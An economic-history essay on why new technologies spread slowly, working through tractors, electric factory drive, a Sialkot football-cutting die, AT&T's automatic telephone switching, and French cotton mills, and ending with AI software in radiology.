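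Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and technical features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much buyers paid for each feature, and built an index of quality from these estimates. The index more than doubled over the period, while the real price of the average tractor rose only modestly.

When Manuelli and Seshadri put the actual prices, wages and interest rates into the model, it closely reproduced the number of tractors on farms from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shaped curve. They then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages held constant, farmers in the model had about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held constant, the model fell far short of the actual number of tractors in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses constant made hardly any difference.

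The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose several of the model's parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity every year so that output matched as well. The path between those dates and the outcomes they did not target are a better test. The model does fairly well on these, with a correlation to the historical record of 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices, but it had horses disappearing much faster after 1940 than they did.

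The result also depends on how easily farmers could substitute tractors for horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of horse power led farmers to raise their ratio of tractor power to horse power by about 5.5 per cent. When they set all the model's substitution rates to 1, it predicted far too little tractor adoption.

Obstacles may have existed even though a model without them fits the data, and some farmers in 1929 surely couldn't get a loan. But the model's fit does show that slow adoption alone is poor evidence of a barrier, because farmers who faced none could have adopted just as slowly. Daniel Gross's account of early tractors, from the first section, is compatible with this. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, he adds that farmers quickly adopted the early machines for the few kinds of work that they suited.

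Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that diesel-electric locomotives followed a similar course. An American manufacturer built the first in 1924, but railways adopted them widely only in the 1940s and 1950s, after the engines had improved and wartime wages had made it expensive to run steam locomotives, which needed more workers.

### Why a sensible buyer may wait

Farmers in the tractor model respond to the machines on sale that year, but buyers may also respond to machines that nobody has built yet. Nathan Rosenberg, another economic historian, made this argument in *On Technological Expectations* (1976, reprinted in his 1982 book *Inside the Black Box*), where he held that economists had neglected how buyers expect a technology to change. A firm that expects a better machine soon often has good reason to refuse a profitable one, though the refusal looks irrational if we assume that the machine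 will stay as it is.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves a firm $30,000 a year. The firm plans six years ahead, and the machine will have no resale value at the end. A version that saves $50,000 a year will go on sale in two years at the same price. Ignoring interest, the firm has three choices:

| Choice | Savings over six years | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now and keep the machine | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
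| Wait two years and buy the better version | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Buy now and replace it in two years | $260,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |

Waiting is best, and 10 per cent interest doesn't change the ranking. An outsider who looks only at the top row sees a firm passing up $80,000 and may blame ignorance or inertia.

Whether the firm should wait depends heavily on the price of the machine. Buying now and replacing the machine later gives the firm two extra years of savings, worth $60,000, but it has to buy a second machine. If the machine cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, the firm would gain $240,000 by buying now and upgrading, and only $190,000 by waiting. So the case for waiting is strong for steam engines and factories, where owners can't recover most of what they spend, and weak for anything users can abandon at little cost when something better arrives.

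Early buyers also risked ending up with a machine that nobody had yet got to work properly. Rosenberg noted that many entrepreneurs had gone bankrupt by moving too soon, and quoted Karl Marx's remark that "the trail-blazers generally go bankrupt" while others buy up their buildings and machinery cheaply.

There is some direct evidence that buyers think this way. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modeled firms that expect improvements, tested the model on data and found support for Rosenberg. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, Paul David concluded that a government policy that speeds up innovation among machine makers can slow adoption among their customers, who fear that whatever they buy will soon be obsolete.

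The argument assumes that buyers can foresee improvement, but Rosenberg himself later collected cases in which experts could not. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* he describes a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences that concluded in 1940 that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Buyers who made mistakes like this would buy earlier, because they would underestimate the benefit of waiting. Expected improvement explains delay best where buyers have seen prices fall or models improve for several years.

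We can get a rough idea of how much it mattered for tractors. Someone who rents out a tractor has to recover the fall in its value over the year, and it loses more value if next year's tractors will be better for the money. Leaving out running costs, Manuelli and Seshadri's formula for the yearly rent is:

rent = price × [1 − (1 − d) / (1 + r) × c]

Here d is the share of the machine that wears out in a year, r is the interest rate, and c is next year's cost of a given quality of tractor divided by this year's. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, wear is 10 per cent and interest is 5 per cent. If tractors never improve, c is 1 and the rent is $143. If the cost of a given quality falls by 10 per cent a year, c is 0.9 and the rent rises to $229, although the tractor does the same work.

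Between 1920 and 1955 that cost fell by about a third, or a little over 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the rent is about $153, only 7 per cent more than with no improvement. Over those decades the prospect of better tractors was a small deterrent compared with wages and the quality of the tractors already on sale. It probably mattered more before the mid-1920s, when quality-adjusted prices were falling steeply.

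### If the machines had stopped improving

The lag for steam engines or tractors includes years when buyers were slow to take up a machine that would already have paid for itself, but also years when the machine would not yet have paid for itself or when buyers were waiting for a better one. The lag is therefore not a direct measure of how long people take to absorb a technology that stays the same.

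In the example, suppose the firm learns that the better version will never come. Waiting two years would now gain it only $20,000, while buying immediately gains it $80,000, so it buys immediately. The halt in improvement brings the purchase forward by two years, which is a one-time gain, but the machine saves $30,000 a year instead of $50,000 for as long as the firm uses it.

Installed steam horsepower in Britain rose nearly fivefold between 1800 and 1830, although mill engines hardly changed in design. A horsepower in Manchester cost £20.4 a year at both dates, and only the Cornish engines, which supplied 5 to 10 per cent of the power, improved much. The growth of the cotton industry helped steam spread, and the expiry of Watt's patent in 1800 may have too. So a technology can keep spreading for decades with little improvement. But steam engines added only 0.02 per cent a year to the growth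 of output per worker in those years, and steamships with the marine engines of the 1830s could not have carried cargo to the Far East at a profit.

Later improvements mattered even more for computers. Around 1949, the prevailing view was that a few machines could satisfy world demand. Rosenberg argues that Thomas Watson, IBM's president, was not necessarily far wrong about the computer as it then existed, a machine with 18,000 vacuum tubes that filled a room more than 100 feet long. Watson overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

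Some improvement would have continued even without new designs, because people learn from using a machine. Airlines that flew Pratt and Whitney's JT3D jet engine saw maintenance costs rise in the first year, as parts wore out in ways the designers had not foreseen. Once engineers had fixed these problems, the costs typically fell to 30 per cent of their initial level over a decade. Similarly, Bell Laboratories could find many of the programming faults that Rosenberg describes in its first electronic telephone exchanges only after real callers had begun to use them.

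## Rebuilding the workplace: electric power in factories

A mill owner who replaced a waterwheel with a steam engine could leave the rest of the mill mostly unchanged, because the engine turned the same shafts and drove the same machines. For years, many manufacturers used electric motors for little more than turning those shafts. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the motor. In the United States, that happened mostly in the 1920s, some forty years after a factory first used an electric motor.

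In 1990 Paul David made this delay the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrive late, in a paper comparing the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Economists were then puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little, and David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Newer studies of individual factories and counties support parts of his account and cast doubt on others.

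### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983) used the engineering journals of the time to reconstruct how factories distributed power in *From Shafts to Wires*. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or waterwheel drove all the machines by turning line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

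All the shafting turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped. The belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the holes.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. The early motors were tiny, and the first reliable ones of more than one horsepower appeared in 1885. At first, owners of large plants put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motors let the mill use power from a dam upriver but changed nothing on the factory floor.

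A change like this could not save much money, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's output. Even halving the fuel bill would have cut total costs by about 1.5 per cent at most.

Some manufacturers went further in the 1890s and gave each department its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. With group drive, factories typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

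Electric wiring also gave companies more choice in the shape of their factories. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built one in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts.

Under unit drive, every machine has its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines, because it needed far more motor capacity than driving a group of machines with one motor. Suppose each of ten machines needs 5 horsepower at full load but uses only 0.7 on average. They rarely all work hard at once, so one 8-horsepower motor can drive the group, but ten separate motors need a total of 50 horsepower. Devine reports that, in practice, unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

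In return, manufacturers could put machines wherever they liked, including in the order of the work, so that material moved steadily forward through the plant. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy casting instead of moving the casting to a machine. The Government Printing Office in Washington fitted forty more presses into the same building. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. David and Wright note that manufacturers could also lay out the whole process on a single storey. They could rewire or repair one department while the others kept working.

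These benefits mattered much more than the savings on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, told a technical society that manufacturers often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from people who had chosen electric drive and liked it, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

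### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had grown slowly and output per unit of capital was lower than in 1899. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 per cent and output per unit of capital by 52 per cent. These gains account for the jump in manufacturing's TFP growth to more than 5 per cent a year.

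David and Wright found that TFP growth was faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, where growth had already been unusually fast in the earlier decade. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises evenly, like yeast, and growth that pops up here and there, like mushrooms. They see the growth of the 1920s as yeast-like, which suggests a common cause.

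Part of the surge could have been a rebound from the First World War. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, note that the war may have depressed productivity in many industries between 1909 and 1919. But the rebound can't have been very large overall. David and Wright estimate that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5 per cent a year before the war. At that rate, it would have risen from its 1909 level to about 193 on Devine's scale in 1919, only 3 or 4 per cent above the actual figure.

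A larger gap in the evidence is that the share of motors in factory power does not show how many of them drove single machines, and Devine found that nobody had ever collected figures on this. He inferred that unit drive became the most common method only after the war, because engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, machine tools designed for their own motors were slow to appear, and cheap purchased electricity came late. He also pointed out that motor capacity grew much faster than other capital in the 1920s, as it would if factories were moving to unit drive. The case for reorganisation depends on this good but indirect evidence.

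### Why manufacturers waited

David and Wright blame the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. The owner of such a factory can't recover what it cost to build, so replacing it saves money only if the full cost of a new plant, including construction, is lower than the old one's running costs. The table gives invented costs per unit of output, in dollars.

| | Old plant, already paid for | New plant with shafts | New plant with unit drive |
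|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Materials and power | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Buildings and machines | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 10.00 | 13.00 | 11.00 |
| Total if wages rise by 60 per cent | 13.60 | 16.60 | 13.40 |

Anyone building a new factory would choose unit drive, which costs $11 instead of $13, but the owner of the old plant would be right to keep it, since it costs $10. In a slow-growing industry, few firms build new factories, so the better design can take decades to spread even though everyone knows about it.

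Many owners compromised by adding motors to their existing equipment, which saved the cost of a new factory but kept most of the old layout. The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms their first chance to build a fully electric plant.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found direct evidence that old investments affected whether factories switched to electricity. He used state records of North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, which are valuable because the national census returns for individual factories in those years no longer exist. Factories that ran on steam were more likely to switch than those that ran on water, whose owners had money tied up in the older source of power. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to switch than those owned by individuals or partnerships, which Damron takes as a sign that some owners could not raise the money.

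Higher wages could change the choice, as they did with tractors, and in the last row of the table they make unit drive the cheapest option. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year came to the United States from Europe. The war stopped that flow, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Moving materials accounted for more than 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 survey that Damron cites, so a layout that cut unnecessary handling had become much more valuable.

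David and Wright found that in the 1920s, industries where output per hour grew faster also tended to be those where output per unit of capital grew faster. Rising wages alone would normally have led firms to use more machines per worker and get less output from each machine. The finding therefore supports their view that firms had found a better way to work as well as a reason to save labour.

The price of power was the other large obstacle. In 1909 manufacturers generated 64 per cent of the power for their motors on site, which meant buying and running a power plant as well as the motors. By 1919 they bought 57 per cent of it from utilities. Larger steam turbines had made power cheaper to generate, and alternating current could carry it further. David and Wright also credit political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns and let them build regional networks. The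 real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially after 1914–17.

A manufacturer with cheap power still needed suitable machines. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for this, but one engineer complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign.

Manufacturers also had to learn how to use unit drive to gain from it. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers, and its engineers planned and installed the equipment free of charge. The company's business was selling electricity, but this service also gave its customers free advice on reorganising their work.

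### Britain's smaller gains

British manufacturers could buy much of the same technology as American ones, but they got less out of it. Bakker and colleagues report that British factories produced about half as much per hour as American factories in 1899 and only 37 per cent as much in 1938. Total factor productivity in the whole British economy grew by about 0.7 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, roughly a third of the comparable American rate for 1919 to 1941.

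Between 1907 and 1930 British manufacturers added enough capital for their output per hour to grow 1 per cent a year faster than in American factories, but it grew 1.2 per cent a year more slowly. A lack of investment therefore does not explain the difference. Nearly two-thirds of the shortfall came from falling efficiency, meaning that British firms got less and less out of their equipment compared with the best practice of the time.

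Economists have suggested several reasons for the gap. According to *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), David and Wright trace part of it to a shortage of cheap purchased power in British industrial districts. They make this argument in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of their essay. David and Wright also stress that national institutions affect how far employers can upgrade their workforce. Bakker and colleagues point to weaker competition in Britain, which imposed tariffs and encouraged cartels in the 1930s, though those policies came too late to explain a gap that had already widened by 1930. They also cite evidence that American firms were much more willing than European ones to scrap old machinery. Higher American wages would have encouraged this, for the reason shown in the table.

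### How much of the surge came from electricity

To estimate electricity's effect, David compared industries and found that total factor productivity (TFP) growth sped up more in those where motor power per worker grew faster. According to Damron, such studies attribute between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929 to electrification.

Bakker and colleagues repeated the exercise with new estimates for 38 industries. They adjusted TFP for the rising quality of labour, since workers had more schooling than earlier generations. They found a smaller effect of motors in the 1920s than David had, and no reliable effect in the 1930s. They estimated that electricity added 0.23 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the private economy in the 1920s, about 14 per cent of the total of 1.63 points. Spillovers, the gains that manufacturers got from motors beyond the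 normal return on their investment in them, made up 0.16 of the 0.23 points.

The economy-wide figure looks small partly because manufacturing produced only about a quarter of the economy's value added. But manufacturing also accounted for about three-quarters of TFP growth in that decade, or roughly 1.2 points a year. The spillovers are only about an eighth of those 1.2 points, well below the range Damron reports.

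Comparing industries could understate the effect of electricity. If unit drive had raised productivity equally in every industry, industries with more motors would have gained no more than the others, and the comparison would have shown no effect. David and Wright's finding that the gains were spread so evenly makes this a serious possibility. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because industries that were thriving for other reasons built more new plants, and those plants came with unit drive. Bakker and colleagues say that there is no agreed way to measure spillovers and that their results should be treated with caution.

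Bakker and colleagues agree that the gains were widely spread, but they draw a different conclusion. Between 1899 and 1941 the industries that contributed most to TFP growth were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming, partly because they were so large. The ranking of industries by TFP growth also changed a great deal from one decade to the next. Bakker and colleagues see this as evidence of many separate sources of progress, which they trace to American education, research and competition. They treat electricity as one important cause among many.

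Damron's records allow a more direct comparison between cotton mills that switched to electricity and mills that did not. The share of the state's mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent by 1926. Damron followed the same mills over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as a good location. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those that did not.

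Extra machinery and energy explain relatively little of the rise in output per worker, which fits the idea that the gains came from better organisation of the work. Damron found no sign that electrified factories made better products or ran more night shifts, two benefits that engineers had promised. He also can't rule out that some owners made other improvements in the year they electrified, perhaps because a new manager had arrived.

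### Fast gains near cheap power

Fiszbein and colleagues dispute that the gains had to be slow. They used census figures for industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940, and exploited the fact that early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances. Factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant therefore had cheaper power, which mattered most to industries that used a lot of electricity, such as flour milling.

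The method compares productivity growth in industries that used a lot of power with growth in those that used little, both near hydropower and elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that productivity near hydropower rose by 40 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, while elsewhere it rose by 25 and 22 per cent. The gap is 10 points near hydropower and 3 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 7 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the influence of anything that helped all industries near hydropower equally, or that helped industries using a lot of power everywhere.

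They found an effect of about 4 per cent by 1900 and about 11 per cent by 1920, after which it stayed roughly level. When they instead compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, they saw no gains until 1930, much as earlier researchers had. They conclude that manufacturers could adapt quickly once they had cheap power, and that most of the country was waiting for it. By 1895 about 10 per cent of American manufacturing patents already involved electricity, so inventors were already working on suitable machinery.

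This is a strong challenge to the idea that reorganisation takes decades, but it does not settle the question. Fuel was a very small part of most factories' costs, so cheaper power alone could hardly have raised output per worker by 11 per cent. Fiszbein and colleagues also found that the industries that benefited used more capital per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers, and had a wider range of occupations. Reorganisation therefore seems to account for much of the gain, and apparently happened within ten or twenty years.

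The data cover groups of factories rather than individual ones. If many of the factories near hydropower were new, the results show that firms could build good electric factories quickly, but not that they could rebuild old ones quickly. That would be consistent with David and Wright's account.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that 1 per cent more electric power per unit of output raised output per worker by 1.5 per cent. That can't be true in general. By their own figures, electric power per worker in the average industry rose about a hundredfold between 1890 and 1910, but Devine's figures show that output per hour in manufacturing rose only about 31 per cent between 1889 and 1909. Their estimate probably includes some noise or the effect of another advantage of being near hydropower.

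Damron also found that factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within 30 kilometres. The two studies differ on the distance, but both indicate that limited access to power held many factories back.

### When the forty years began

The forty-year delay runs from the early 1880s to the early 1920s. Other starting points are just as defensible for some purposes:

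| Event | Year | Years until 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial power station opens in New York | 1882 | 38 |
| First factory probably uses an electric motor | 1883 | 37 |
| Reliable motors of more than one horsepower appear | 1885 | 35 |
| Alternating-current motors go on sale | 1892 | 28 |
| Niagara Falls begins to supply cheap power to factories | 1895 | 25 |
| Real price of utility power falls substantially | 1914–17 | 3 to 6 |

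A productivity lag counted from the earliest dates, such as 1882, includes ten years in which the motors were still improving and about twenty more in which most manufacturers could not buy cheap power. The year 1914 is a better starting point for measuring how long firms take to reorganise around a technology that is cheap and ready to use. Counted from then, the delay was only a few years, though some firms had been learning how to use motors since the 1890s, and others had learned from them.

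The end of the period is also uncertain. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, factories near hydropower were already more productive by 1900, less than twenty years after the first factory motor. The national figures began to show large gains only once most factories could get the same power.

The history also gives some idea of what would have happened if motors had stopped improving. Alternating-current motors were on sale by 1892, but their speed was hard to vary, which put off many manufacturers. Engineers did not solve this problem in the following years, but it mattered less as factories came to use more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds. Devine could not tell whether the motors caused this change or merely benefited from it. Either way, factories found far more uses for a motor that still had the same drawback.

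If engineers had also stopped improving generators and power lines in 1892, most manufacturers would still have had to make their own electricity. The gains would have been much smaller, and they would probably have stayed close to the rivers for much longer.

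## Skills, incentives and rules that hold a technology back

Rebuilding a factory is expensive, which helps explain why the owners of old ones put off electric drive. But people also leave cheap improvements unused, even some that fit easily into the existing workplace. The clearest evidence comes from Sialkot, Pakistan, where firms make about 30 million footballs a year. Economists gave manufacturers there a tool that would have paid for itself within weeks, and most didn't use it.

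### A die that saved leather

A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. A worker cuts them from a sheet of artificial leather by placing a metal die on it, like a pastry cutter, and bringing down a hydraulic press. He wastes about 8 per cent of the sheet when cutting hexagons, which fit together without gaps, and 20 to 24 per cent when cutting pentagons, which don't.

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers first offered a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement for the industry, but the consultant found none. Then one of the researchers saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that laid out its pentagons differently. He and an architect designed a die to copy the pattern, which mathematicians had published in 1990. With the new die, a cutter got about 275 pentagons from a sheet instead of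 about 250.

At the median firm, this cut the leather cost of the pentagons by 6.76 per cent. Pentagons account for about a third of the leather cost of a ball, and leather for about 45 per cent of the total cost. The saving is therefore 0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45, or about 1 per cent of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the owner paid for all the extra time, the extra wages would reduce the saving by only about 0.15 percentage points, because cutters' wages are less than half a per cent of costs.

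A saving of 1 per cent is worthwhile in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. The median firm would save about $413 a month. A die and the matching changes to other equipment cost about $208 per cutter, which the median firm would recover in 43 days. American and British companies commonly accept investments that take one to four years to pay back.

In May 2012 the economists divided 132 firms at random into three groups. They gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. To test whether lack of money was the obstacle, they gave $300 in cash, the cost of the die, to another 18. The other 79 received nothing. By August 2013 only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with the die, as had one firm that had received nothing and bought its own dies.

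Of the 18 firms that explained why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than nine in ten firms in Sialkot pay cutters a fixed rate per ball, so a cutter gains nothing by saving leather and loses money if he works more slowly. In later tests, a sheet took 172 seconds with the new die, against a typical 135 with the old one. The new die cuts more panels from each sheet, so each pentagon took about 16 per cent longer. Since pentagons are about a third of the cutting, a practised cutter would have earned about 5 per cent less per hour. Beginners were slower, and no cutter knew in advance how slow he would be.

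Accounts from several firms also suggested that workers were telling owners the die was worse than it was. The firm that had bought its own dies, one of the largest in the city, paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus instead of a rate per ball.

This evidence suggested that pay was the obstacle, so the economists designed a second experiment. In September 2013, 31 of the 35 firms were still making footballs. The economists reminded all 31 about the die. At 15 of them, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the new design. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms that received the offer had adopted the die, compared with none of the 13 that did not.

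These are small numbers, so Atkin and colleagues compared the result with all of the nearly 26 million ways they could have divided the firms. None would have given a larger effect. The experiment doesn't show which part of the offer worked, since the owners got an explanation and a demonstration as well as the bonuses. But the bonuses can't have mattered mainly as a subsidy. Costs alone could explain why firms had refused the die only if most of them faced interest rates of more than 14 per cent a month, and they reported paying 9 to 25 per cent a year.

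During a factory visit in the second experiment, a cutter told the survey team privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pentagons a sheet with the die, then told the owner that he got only two to four. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

The owners did not need the economists' help to offer workers a bonus for using the die, but they rarely changed pay. Ten of 24 firms kept the head cutter's rate the same for 13 months while prices rose by about 8 per cent. The economists asked 18 owners why they had not tied pay to the new die. The most common answer, given by six, was that workers would then expect more bonuses.

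The quick spread of an older die suggests that pay caused much of the delay with the new one. In 1994 firms in Sialkot began to use a die that cut two pentagons at a time. It saved no leather but made cutters faster, so owners and cutters both wanted it. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. They were recalling events from two decades earlier, but six months is much faster than the new die's adoption. Word of mouth might eventually have spread the new die, and one more firm without the offer adopted it in the following half-year. But as long as the pay scheme stayed the same, every cutter would still have had a reason to argue against it.

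### The work around the switchboard

AT&T was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century and ran most of the country's telephones. In its early exchanges an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and its last manual exchange closed in 1978.

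*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took ninety years to automate its telephone switching. The company had plenty of capital, understood the technology and made its own equipment, so lack of money or information can't explain the delay.

In the first three decades, AT&T was slow to adopt automatic telephone switches partly because early trials showed no savings over operators. By the late 1910s the switches matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T's engineers expected savings in large cities. But by then the company had spent forty years arranging its business around operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. The switches only connected calls, so AT&T still needed a way to do this other work.

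Telephone numbers in large cities could not be dialed, because they consisted of an exchange name followed by four digits. AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange name. The company also had to issue new handsets and directories, rewire its exchanges, and use newspapers, radio and films to teach the public to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

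Feigenbaum and Gross built a model in which mixing hand and machine methods in connected tasks is costly. In an invented example, a telephone company spends 80 cents per customer when people do both the switching and the billing. A machine saves 15 cents on either task, but a mismatch between the two adds 20 cents. If the company automates only the switching, the cost rises to 85 cents (80 − 15 + 20), even if the machine is free. If it automates both, the cost falls to 50 cents.

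Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to compare cities of up to 100,000 people before and after the local telephone exchange switched to dial, with cities that had not yet switched as a comparison group. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and total employment in the telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent, although the companies hired more clerks, mechanics and managers.

Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, the size of the town mattered most. With 45,000 subscribers there are more than a billion possible pairs of callers. A city with 50,000 subscribers has 25 times as many as a town with 2,000, but about 625 times as many possible connections. Few of those pairs ever speak, but the operators' work still grew faster than the number of customers, so automatic switching saved far more in cities. By 1940 the pattern was stark:

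| Cities ranked by size in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| Largest 50 | 98% |
| 51st to 100th | 79% |
| 101st to 500th | 31% |
| All smaller ones in the sample | 7% |

Even small independent companies bought Strowger's switches early, especially for rural exchanges where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged AT&T to automate its telephone exchanges. AT&T was a monopoly for most of this period, and regulators limited its profit to a fair return on its capital. Such a limit can weaken the incentive to cut costs, but it can also favour machines over workers. If regulators allow a 6 per cent return, a company that spends $10 million on switches can justify $600,000 a year in profit, while paying wages to operators justifies none. Feigenbaum and Gross also note that Britain took from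 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under quite different rules. But in both countries a state postal service ran the telephones, so the comparison doesn't show what competition would have done.

Telephone operators had good reason to dislike automation. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working a decade later. Young women who came after them found other jobs, many in offices, and their overall employment did not fall.

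Automatic switching spread partly because towns grew until it was worth the cost, and partly through decades of work by engineers and managers. If switches had stopped improving in 1919, the big cities would probably still have converted, but many small towns would have kept their operators for much longer.

### Learning to run a cotton mill

Unlike AT&T, which had to change a business that already worked, the first French cotton mills had no earlier business to copy. Households had spun cotton until the new machines arrived, and firms took over only around 1800 (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020, *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*). Mill owners had to work out where to put the machines, how to bring power to them and how to move the cotton between them.

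Juhász and colleagues collected records of individual plants from French archives to see how well the owners managed. At first, productivity was low on average and varied widely from mill to mill. Average productivity grew fast in the following decades, mainly because the least productive mills disappeared.

That pattern helps to separate the effect of learning from that of better machinery. In an invented example, five mills produce 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 units per worker, an average of 10. If better machines raised output by a third everywhere, the average would rise to about 13.3 and the best mill would reach about 21. If the two worst mills closed and two new ones with a sensible layout opened, producing 12 and 14, the average would rise to 13.2 but the best mill would stay at 16. The French records look more like the second case.

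In other industries, which had not needed to reorganise when new technology arrived, productivity growth did not come from the bottom of the productivity range in this way. This supports the idea that layout was the obstacle, although industries differ in many other respects and weak mills can close for many reasons. Because productivity varied so widely among mills in the early years, an average mill from that period would be a misleading guide to what the new machines could do.

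Mill owners overcame this obstacle by trying different layouts. Knowledge of the good ones spread, and newcomers started with better methods. Of the obstacles in these cases, this one was the most likely to disappear with time, because owners could see the results in their own accounts and anyone could open a better mill nearby. Even so, it took decades, and it would have taken longer if the bad mills had stayed open.

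### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By the end of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,000 devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress, and radiologists' average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

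Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) followed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time reading scans. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. Software that halved reading time would therefore free about 18 per cent of a radiologist's day. A department of ten could then manage with about eight, or keep all ten and take on more patients, and demand for scans has been growing.

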